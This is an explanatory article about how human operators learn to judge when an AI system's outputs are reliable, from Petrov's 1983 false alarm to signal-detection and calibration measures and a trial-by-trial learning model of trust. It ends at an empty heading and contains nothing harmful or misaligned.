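# How Operators Learn, Lose and Keep a Sense of When an AI System Is Reliable

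## What it means to know when an AI system is reliable

An operator's sense of reliability is the ability to tell, case by case, when to rely on the output of an AI system. Radiologists need it when software marks a spot on a scan. Pilots, weather forecasters, control-room engineers and military officers need it too, and often have only seconds to act on an output or set it aside. Operators develop this ability mostly through practice, find it hard to put into words, and can lose it without noticing. Psychologists and engineers began studying it with autopilots, alarms and other automated equipment, long before the present generation of AI.

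### What Petrov knew

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov made one of the best-known judgements of this kind shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He was in command at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer sorted the satellites' infrared signals into missile launches and background. That night it registered one launch from the United States and then four more, and the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. As Podvig recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

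Petrov was right that the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) concluded in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds over a missile field in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensor when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up near the autumn equinox. Few people would now call the program in that computer AI, but Petrov, like anyone who works with an AI system today, had an output and no time to redo the analysis behind it.

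Petrov knew a lot about the warning system that his console did not show. He had worked on it since its beginnings in the 1970s, and in an interview for The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999) he called it "raw" and said that it had been rushed into service. He was also deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal and Cournoyer, 2022), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that the console gave the alarm a reliability grade of 3, the highest there was, and that this grade first made Petrov doubt the alarm. The paper quotes a later assessment that the system could not technically have reached that grade in the conditions of that night. An officer who had never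 worked on the software would probably have seen the grade as a reason to trust the alarm.

Other parts of his reasoning had nothing to do with the computer. Some of it was knowledge about war. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also mentioned that ground radar showed no attack. This was weak evidence so early on, since the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon and would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites. He did not know about the clouds. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the alignment may have been the first since the system entered service the year before, in which case no operator had seen this failure before.

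The story has become exaggerated over time. Petrov's accounts all date from years afterwards, and they vary. In a 2016 interview, which GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) draws on, he attributed the decision more to gut feeling than to logic. He also said later that he had thought the odds were 50/50. He probably did not save the world, either. Podvig argues that higher command centres would likely have recognised the alarm as false, and that the Soviet leadership would have waited for nuclear detonations before launching anything. Still, the decision took some nerve, since the satellites' designers took particular pride in having computers rather than people assess the signals, as the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's own research site, points out.

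A more awkward problem with the case is that one correct rejection cannot show whether an officer had a sense of the system's reliability or simply disbelieved its warnings. An officer who dismissed every attack warning out of habit would also have been right that night, and on every other night of the Cold War. Such habits did exist. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised it as an error and ignored it. The incident is good evidence that people who work with unreliable equipment learn to suspect it, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a false alarm from a true one, because no true one ever came.

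### Knowing more than one can tell

Petrov's "funny feeling" is an example of what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say which features gave it away. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a series of small curves, but hardly any of them could state the rule that relates the curves to their speed. In Polanyi's account, a skilled person attends *from* many small clues *to* the whole they form, barely noticing the clues themselves. An experienced operator may likewise see that an output looks wrong before finding the reason, or without ever finding one. Operators therefore cannot put everything they know in a manual. Their explanations are also a poor measure of this knowledge, because a lucky guess and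 a trained perception can feel the same to the person who has them. To find out which one an operator has, somebody must compare many of that operator's decisions with what turned out to be true.

### Trust, technical knowledge and skill

Surveys about trust in AI do not measure an operator's sense of when a system is reliable. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites a poll in which 82 percent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it, and contrasts this with videos of drivers asleep at the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot engaged. So the trust people report does not reliably predict what they do. Even if it did, general trust would still be a single level that a person applies to everything. An operator can go from accepting 60 percent of a system's outputs to accepting 90 percent and be no better at picking out the bad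 ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing when it errs. Knowing one can help with the other, as it seems to have helped Petrov, but it can also mislead. The designers of the Soviet satellites understood their instrument better than anyone, and they chose a viewing angle that grazed the edge of the Earth so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. According to an analysis by Forden and colleagues, the same geometry let clouds act as mirrors in September 1983. Petrov told The Christian Science Monitor (*US and Russia nukes*) that a secret year-long investigation attributed the alarm to a rare but predictable reflection, though apparently nobody had predicted it.

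Skill at the task is harder to separate from the sense of reliability, since a good radiologist who disagrees with the software has a reason to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues separated them with a game in which workers hired online judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI system called Marvin. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so workers could not become good at spotting defects and could learn only when Marvin tended to be wrong. On each round, the worker either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed a button that supplied the correct one for no pay. Over many rounds, average play moved closer to the best possible, although the experimenters dropped the worst-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which makes the result look somewhat better. So people can learn when a system fails without being able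 to do its job or knowing how it works. In real work, these three abilities usually come together, and an operator's own skill is often the only means of checking an output.

### Error boundaries and mental models

Marvin's users had to learn its error boundary, the division between the inputs that a system gets right and those that it gets wrong. Formally, for a system *h* that gives the answer *h(x)* to the input *x*, the error boundary is a function that assigns "true" to *x* when *h(x)* is correct and "false" when it is not. The decision boundary, a more familiar term in machine learning, divides the inputs by the answer that the system gives. For example, a program that sorts patients into high and low risk has a decision boundary between the two groups. The program might misjudge elderly patients with high blood pressure in both groups, in which case its error boundary would separate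 those patients from the rest.

An operator's mental model is what the operator believes about how the system behaves and where it fails. For the game, Bansal and colleagues reduce it to a second function, which assigns "true" to the inputs on which the person trusts the system and "false" to the rest. The mental model need not use the same information as the system. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets even though the electronic record doesn't show it, while the software may have every recent laboratory result.

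The two functions can differ in either direction. In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about small circles, a simpler error boundary than real systems usually have. One worker first learned to distrust only small red circles. Her mental model left out some of the failures, so she kept accepting Marvin's answers about small blue circles and lost money each time until she worked out that colour did not matter. Had she concluded that Marvin was bad at small shapes in general, she would have rejected correct answers about small squares.

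Each decision to accept or override therefore has four possible outcomes. With the payments from the game, they are:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | correct acceptance: +4 cents | false acceptance: −16 cents |
| **Operator overrides** | false override: 0 | correct override: 0 |

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's correct outputs and overriding its wrong ones. Researchers assess how close an operator comes to this with measures such as discrimination (how well the operator tells correct outputs from wrong ones) and calibration (how closely the operator's estimate of how often the system is correct matches the actual rate).

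False acceptances come in two forms. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes an apparent example from the war with Iran. The US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when the report was found to be entirely false. An analyst working with AI had misidentified the cargo, though how the analyst used the AI is not publicly known. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. This would have happened at Serpukhov-15 if the system had missed a real launch and the crew had taken the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong. Operators have less occasion to doubt the system in an omission error because there is no recommendation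 to question. Keating classes both errors as automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence supports.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether an operator should accept an output depends on the stakes as well as on the chance that it is right. Suppose that a correct acceptance gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and overriding costs nothing. Let *p* be the chance that this particular output is correct. Accepting it is then worth, on average,

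*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

while overriding is worth zero. The operator does better by accepting only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In the Marvin game, *G* was 4 cents and *L* was 16, so the threshold was 16/20, or 80 percent. When a mistake loses as much as a success gains, as with a draft email that somebody will read over anyway, the threshold is 50 percent. If *G* = 1 and *L* = 99, a plausible ratio for a drug dose in an intensive care unit, the threshold is 99 percent.

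Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of the time. Out of every hundred cases, ninety are routine, and the system gets 99.9 percent of those right. The other ten are unusual in some way, and it gets only half of those right. An office worker with *G* = *L* = 1 who accepts every output gains about 90 points per hundred cases. A colleague who can spot the ten unusual cases and overrides the system on them also gains about 90, because when the stakes are even, accepting an output that is right half the time gains nothing on average. In the office, then, workers only need to know that the system is nearly always right.

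If the same two people use the same system in the intensive care unit, where *L* = 99, the one who accepts everything now loses about 409 points per hundred cases, while the one who can spot the odd cases gains 81. Someone who trusts nothing and does all the work by hand gets zero. The software hasn't changed, and the two users' results differ only because one of them can tell the two sorts of case apart. That ability added no points in the office, and nobody there had any reason to develop it.

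High thresholds are also hard to verify from experience. Even if a nurse has watched a system give a hundred correct outputs in a row on what looks like one kind of case, the system may still fall short of the 99 percent threshold. A system that is right only 98 percent of the time will produce such a run about 13 percent of the time.

Overriding usually takes some time or effort. If this amounts to a loss of *C* each time, for example because the operator has to work out the dose by hand, the threshold falls to (*L* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*). With *C* = 10 in the intensive care example, it falls from 99 to 89 percent. A busy operator is therefore right to accept the system's output somewhat more often than an idle one, up to a point.

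Petrov's 50/50 estimate makes more sense in this light. He did not need to be confident that the alarm was false, because confirming a false attack could have been so much worse than the alternative that he would have needed much better than even odds of a real attack to accept the alarm. Rejecting a real attack would also have done harm, which counts toward *G* because a correct acceptance would have avoided it. But if Podvig is right that Soviet forces would have waited for detonations before launching, losing a few minutes of warning would have mattered less than people usually assume.

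Most operators face smaller stakes than Petrov did, and face them many times a day. For them, and for whoever assigns them to work with an AI system, the practical questions are how people learn to judge its reliability well enough for the stakes, how they lose that ability, and how to test and maintain it on the job.

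## How the skill is measured

Trust questionnaires and acceptance rates are the easiest data to collect about how operators use a system, but neither measures whether the outputs were correct.

Questionnaires predict some behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation between people. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but the behaviour measured was agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. Participants who used the underlying evidence more also tended to score lower, so a low score may come from careful checking rather than a dislike of AI.

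Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that asking operators how good they are at catching errors measures their beliefs about their skill, which can be quite different from the skill itself. They have similar doubts about knowledge tests, because someone who knows that language models invent facts may still miss an invented fact when time is short.

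### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

Acceptance rates record real decisions, but a skilled operator and an unskilled one can have the same rate. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and two operators each accept 950 outputs and override 50. One, the guesser, picks which 50 to override at random. The other, the checker, overrides 40 of the system's 50 errors and 10 correct outputs.

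Signal detection theory uses two rates to score an operator's decisions to accept or override an AI system's outputs. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the operator overrides.

| | Guesser (on average) | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Hit rate | 2.5 of 50 = 5% | 40 of 50 = 80% |
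| False-alarm rate | 47.5 of 950 = 5% | 10 of 950 = 1.05% |
| d' | 0 | 3.15 |

The discrimination index d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two rates on a normal curve:

*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For the guesser, both rates are 5 percent, both *z* values are −1.64, and d' is 0. For the checker, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.0105) is −2.31, so d' is 0.84 + 2.31 = 3.15. The formula assumes that every output leaves the operator with some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average than correct ones, and d' is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

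How much doubt it takes before the operator overrides is a separate matter, and a high d' does not guarantee good results if the operator sets that level badly. Take the stakes from the intensive care example, where accepting a correct output gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 99. The checker gains 940 points from correct acceptances and loses 990 on the ten errors she let through, so she would have done better to work by hand. Had she acted on slighter doubts and overridden 10 percent of the correct outputs, the same d' would have let her catch about 97 percent of the errors, and she would have gained about 700 points. Researchers therefore report a second number, the response bias,

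*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)],

which is positive for an operator who is reluctant to override and negative for one who overrides readily.

Real people do far worse than the checker. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, who judged, for example, skin lesions, colonoscopy videos and possible deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its correct advice 34 percent of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80 percent of the time. These rates correspond to a d' of about 0.43. (Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of *c* but leaves d' unchanged.) The AI was right in roughly 62 percent of the disagreements, so participants would have been right that often if they had always accepted its advice. They were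 actually right about 52 percent of the time. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to make up for their reluctance to change their minds.

### Good calibration without discrimination

Operators can also state how likely they think each output is to be correct, which allows a tester to measure calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the outputs into *M* groups by the operator's stated expectation, compares the average expectation in each group with the system's actual accuracy there, and averages the gaps:

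*ECE* = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*e*ₘ − *a*ₘ|, summed over *m* = 1 to *M*.

In this formula, *N* is the total number of outputs, *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*, *e*ₘ is the operator's average expectation in that group, and *a*ₘ is the system's accuracy in it. A perfect score is zero.

An operator who has read in the manual that the system is right 95 percent of the time can get a perfect calibration score without looking at a single output. If he says "95 percent" for each of 1,000 outputs, they all fall into one group and the error is |0.95 − 0.95| = 0, even though he doesn't know which 50 are wrong.

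The area under the curve (AUC) measures what he lacks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output received a higher expectation than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. His AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. A colleague who can recognise the two sorts of case in the intensive care example says "99.9 percent" for the routine ones and "50 percent" for the unusual ones. Her calibration error is also zero, but her AUC is about 0.96.

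An operator can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. One who says "70 percent" for every correct output and "60 percent" for every wrong one has perfect discrimination and a calibration error of about 0.32. Poor calibration is much easier to correct than poor discrimination. Once she learns that her "60 percent" means "wrong", she can override every error, but the man can't work out which outputs to override by adjusting his 95 percent.

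Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both measures to people reading answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now long out of date. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, equivalent to a d' of roughly 0.3. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers separated right from wrong considerably better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so they had little to go on apart from the wording.

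Even an AUC well above 0.6 leaves many errors mixed in with good outputs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a language model that screens its own answers with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, the model had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers. An operator with the same AUC would face a similar choice between letting errors through and redoing a lot of correct work.

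### Competing measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found at least three definitions of it. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It doesn't distinguish people who guess from people who check, and it counts people as relying on the AI even if they would have given the same answer without it. The switch fraction avoids the second problem by using each person's own answer, recorded first. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

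About half of the studies in the review took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate reliance. This view accounts for whether the advice was correct, but researchers often add the appropriate decisions up into one score. When a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its outputs will raise that score, even if their judgment of the advice hasn't improved. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations had not made people measurably better at telling good advice from bad.

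Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that ten of the reviewed studies use. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which come down to two proportions:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

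In Berger and colleagues' data, these two figures are 34 and 80 percent. For someone who switches at random, they add up to 100 percent, however often that person switches, so a sum of 114 percent is only slightly better than chance.

Both proportions leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the two answers agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. But this exclusion also removes the cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, which may be the most dangerous. These cases are not rare, since when the AI in Berger's data was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the advice gave the same answer as the AI about half the time.

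Another approach, the dominance view, includes these matching cases. It classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Only two of the 22 studies used it.

None of these measures takes the stakes into account. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does, by comparing a person's payoff with what an ideal decision-maker could have earned from the same information. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 images, and each correct final decision earns one point. The AI is right on 90 percent of the 50 sharp images and 30 percent of the 50 blurred ones. When the AI is wrong, the person is right.

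Always following the AI earns 45 + 15 = 60 points, more than the 40 from always ignoring it, so the baseline is 60. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the sharp images and ignore it on the blurred ones, for 45 + 35 = 80 points. If the actual person follows the AI in 60 of the 100 disagreements, without regard to sharpness, they earn 52 points on average. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI exactly 60 times would do so on the 50 sharp images and ten blurred ones, and earn 76.

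The person has lost 28 points compared with the ideal. Four points (80 − 76) come from following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 24 (76 − 52) come from following it on the wrong images, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the 20 points between the baseline and the ideal to compare experiments with different payoffs.

This separation changes the explanation for some earlier results. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice, and the experimenters suspected that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore hardly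 have helped. One weakness of the method is that ideal performance is hard to estimate when every case is different. The main analysis used a generous upper limit, which assumes that the answer to each case is knowable, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

The measures differ a good deal in what a tester has to collect:

| Measure | Recorded first opinion? | Known correct answers? | Other requirements |
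|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | no | no | none |
| Switch fraction | yes | no | none |
| Over- and under-reliance | no | yes | none |
| Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d' | only if limited to disagreements | yes | enough wrong outputs to estimate the hit rate |
| Calibration error and AUC | no | yes | a stated probability for each output |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | yes | yes | enough disagreements of both kinds |
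| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | yes | yes | payoffs, and enough data to estimate the ideal |

A first opinion is easy to get in a laboratory, and 20 of the 22 reviewed studies recorded one, but at work it is often impractical. A control-room engineer cannot give a first opinion about an alarm that has not sounded, and a doctor who has to diagnose every case alone before seeing the software's answer saves no time by using it. For most workplaces, hit and false-alarm rates over all outputs are probably the best measure. These rates reflect the operator's own skill at the task as well as knowledge of the system, but that matters little if the purpose is to find out whether errors get past the operator.

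None of these measures fits conversations with language models well. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that a user may accept one sentence of an answer and reject the next, and that the model's earlier replies can shape a user's question before the model has given any advice to accept. Their suggestions include planting errors in the model's answers and plotting how often people rely on a claim against how often such claims are correct.

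### Testing nurses with good, mediocre and poor AI

Most participants in these experiments are not operators. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI system. A study at Ohio State University came closer to real work. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases in a simulated remote monitoring job. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

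Everyone saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations that marked relevant data, and the prediction and annotations together. They chose cases on which the algorithm performed well, moderately or badly, and analysed the results by how good the predictions were.

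In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report that participants in their study did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases with misleading predictions. When shown a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when they marked data that contradicted it.

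Morey and colleagues therefore argue that organisations should test people and the algorithm together, and should look at strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, because an average can hide the harm done by poor predictions. Suppose 95 of 100 predictions improve performance by about 60 percent, as the best ones did, and the other five worsen it by about 108 percent, as the worst ones did. Average performance would still improve by over 50 percent. Testing the algorithm alone would not reveal the problem either, because it doesn't show whether nurses who see a prediction still catch the mistakes they could have caught without it. Including mediocre predictions in the test shows roughly how bad the system has to get before people would do better without it.

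The argument for testing across the range seems right, though the numbers may not apply to experienced staff. Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, and a nurse on a ward can go and look at the patient. Ten cases per person are enough to compare groups but far too few to measure any one nurse's ability. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake, so a hospital cannot simply rely on its senior staff.

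### How many errors a test needs

Measuring a single operator takes more errors than most people would guess. Suppose that a tester plants 20 wrong outputs among a radiologist's ordinary cases and the radiologist catches 16. The observed hit rate is 80 percent, but luck plays a large part in a test of this size. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95 percent interval of

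[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The radiologist caught 16 of the 20 errors, so the 95 percent confidence interval for her detection rate (*p* = 0.8, *n* = 20, *z* = 1.96) runs from about 58 to 92 percent. She may miss as many as two errors in five or fewer than one in ten. If her false-alarm rate is 1 percent, like the checker's, her d' could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 3.7. The test could not reliably distinguish her from a colleague who caught 12 of the 20.

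The interval narrows slowly as the number of errors grows. If an operator catches 80 out of 100 errors, the interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent, and narrowing it to five points either way takes roughly 250 errors. A system that is right 95 percent of the time produces 20 errors in about 400 cases, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time needs about 20,000 cases to produce as many. As systems improve, testers who rely on natural errors will wait longer, which is the main reason to use seeded errors, though these also give operators practice.

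Scoring final decisions on ordinary cases does not solve this problem, because most of the score comes from the system. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of someone who just passes on the AI's output the AI floor. If the floor is *c* and a person succeeds on a proportion *P* of cases, each case provides only a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of the information about the person that it would provide without the floor. The checker made the right decision on 980 of 1,000 cases with a system whose floor was 95 percent, so her fraction is 1 − 0.95/0.98, or about 3 percent.

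Short tests also produce perfect scores that mean very little. An operator who catches five errors out of five has a hit rate of 100 percent, so *z* is infinite and d' has no usable value. Peh and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the planted errors are like the ones the system makes, and a radiologist who catches 16 crude mistakes might catch far fewer subtle ones. The frequency of errors also matters. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, the models were wrong on 37 to 50 percent of the questions, and across the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI was wrong 23 percent of the time. People who meet an error every few minutes probably look harder than people who meet one a month, so a test with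 frequent errors may overstate the share of errors an operator would catch on an ordinary day.

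## How people learn from an AI system's hits and misses

An operator who finds out whether each output of an AI system was right can use that record to judge the next one. Psychologists study this by asking people for a judgement on every output and showing them the truth straight away. Most people in such experiments improve within a few dozen outputs, but some show no sign of learning.

### Learning what a stated confidence is worth

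Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, and users rely on it. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) that low or miscalibrated confidence led people to reject even accurate suggestions, and that people thought the system more useful when its confidence was high. But Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that current language models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, and underconfident on easy ones. An operator who takes the scores at face value will therefore accept too many outputs on hard tasks and too few on easy ones.

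Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Each of 200 people recruited online watched 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each animation, the screen showed an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, with a confidence rounded to the nearest 10 percent. The participant judged the answer correct or wrong and immediately found out which it was. In fact the colours always had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge an answer only by its stated confidence and what they remembered of earlier answers.

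The AI was simulated and was right half the time, so anyone who accepted everything or rejected everything scored about 50 percent. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four relations between confidence and accuracy:

| Condition | Median confidence when right | Median confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
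| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that, even in the standard condition, an answer with a stated confidence of 60 percent was right about 96 percent of the time. Participants in every condition therefore had to learn for themselves which confidence level best separated right answers from wrong ones. Somebody who knew the distributions could have scored 97 percent.

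With the overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62 percent of the wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted only 19 percent of the wrong answers and 92 percent of the right ones. Calculated from these group averages, d' rose from about 0.3 to 2.3, so participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more or less trusting. Calibration error also fell in all four conditions.

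The reversed condition was much harder. Participants started below chance because they naturally believed the confident answers, which were the wrong ones. The late average of 69 percent combines people who worked out the reversal with people who did not. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who scored 60 percent or less over the last 20 trials as a non-learner, which included 44 percent of participants in the reversed condition and under 15 percent in each of the others. The 44 percent is rough, since over 20 trials someone guessing has about a 13 percent chance of scoring above 60 percent, and someone whose true accuracy is 70 percent has about a 23 percent chance of scoring 60 percent or less. But luck does not easily explain such a large gap between the conditions.

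### What one confident mistake does

Li and Steyvers also built a mathematical model of how participants' expectations changed from trial to trial. It works in log-odds, which turn a probability *p* into log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 90 percent has about 2.2, and 10 percent has about −2.2. If *c* is the confidence that the AI states and *v* is the accuracy that the person expects, the model is

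log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers the person's expectation at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, sets how much the stated confidence affects that expectation. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. A person with *w* = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative *w* expects confident answers to be wrong.

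After each trial, the person compares the outcome with the expectation. If *g* is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the prediction error is *δ* = *g* − *v*, and the two numbers change in proportion to it:

new *b* = *b* + *α* × *δ*

new *w* = *w* + *α* × *δ* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *α* is the learning rate. In the full model, each person has four learning rates, because *b* and *w* each have one rate for right answers and another for wrong answers. Psychologists call this kind of learning from prediction error the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and they first used it to describe conditioning in animals.

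When Li and Steyvers fitted the model, participants began on average with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose that such a person sees an answer with a stated confidence of 90 percent, and it is wrong. With a single learning rate of 0.18, chosen for illustration, the update goes as follows:

1. The expected log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, so the person expected the answer to be right with a probability of about 89 percent.
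2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.
5. The next time the AI states 90 percent, the expected log-odds are 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.179, or about 76 percent.

One confident mistake has lowered the person's expectation by about 13 percentage points. A correct answer would have raised it by only one point, from 89 to 90 percent, because the person already expected the answer to be right. The mistake also raises the accuracy the person expects of answers given with 10 percent confidence, from 29 to 43 percent, because with the lower *w* the person gives less weight to stated confidence, whether high or low.

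Over the 50 trials, fitted baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Fitted sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in both of these conditions and in the standard one. These averages imply that a person using the overconfident AI would start to accept its answers at a stated confidence of about 66 percent. The best threshold was 75 percent, so participants had learned to discount the AI's stated confidence, but not quite enough.

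In the overconfident condition, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29), while sensitivity changed almost entirely after right answers (0.55, against 0.05 after wrong ones). After a confident mistake, people discounted all the AI's figures but did not conclude that the figures were meaningless. Li and Steyvers interpret this as people giving more weight to the most informative feedback. They may be right, but they estimated the rates separately for each condition, and participants could not have known at the start which condition they were in. The uneven rates may partly compensate for something the simple rule leaves out. The model predicted 75 percent of individual decisions, which is good for such a simple rule.

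In the reversed condition, the successful learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15, so they had reversed their original assumption that confident answers were better. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had dropped that assumption but had not concluded that confident answers were worse. After a wrong answer, the learners' sensitivity changed at a rate of 0.50 and the non-learners' at 0.015. Some of this gap is inevitable when researchers sort people by their final scores and then compare how fast they learned. It is more telling that the two groups' baseline trust changed at similar rates. This suggests that the non-learners were responding to the feedback, but were learning about the AI in general when they needed to learn about its confidence.

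### How fast people should learn

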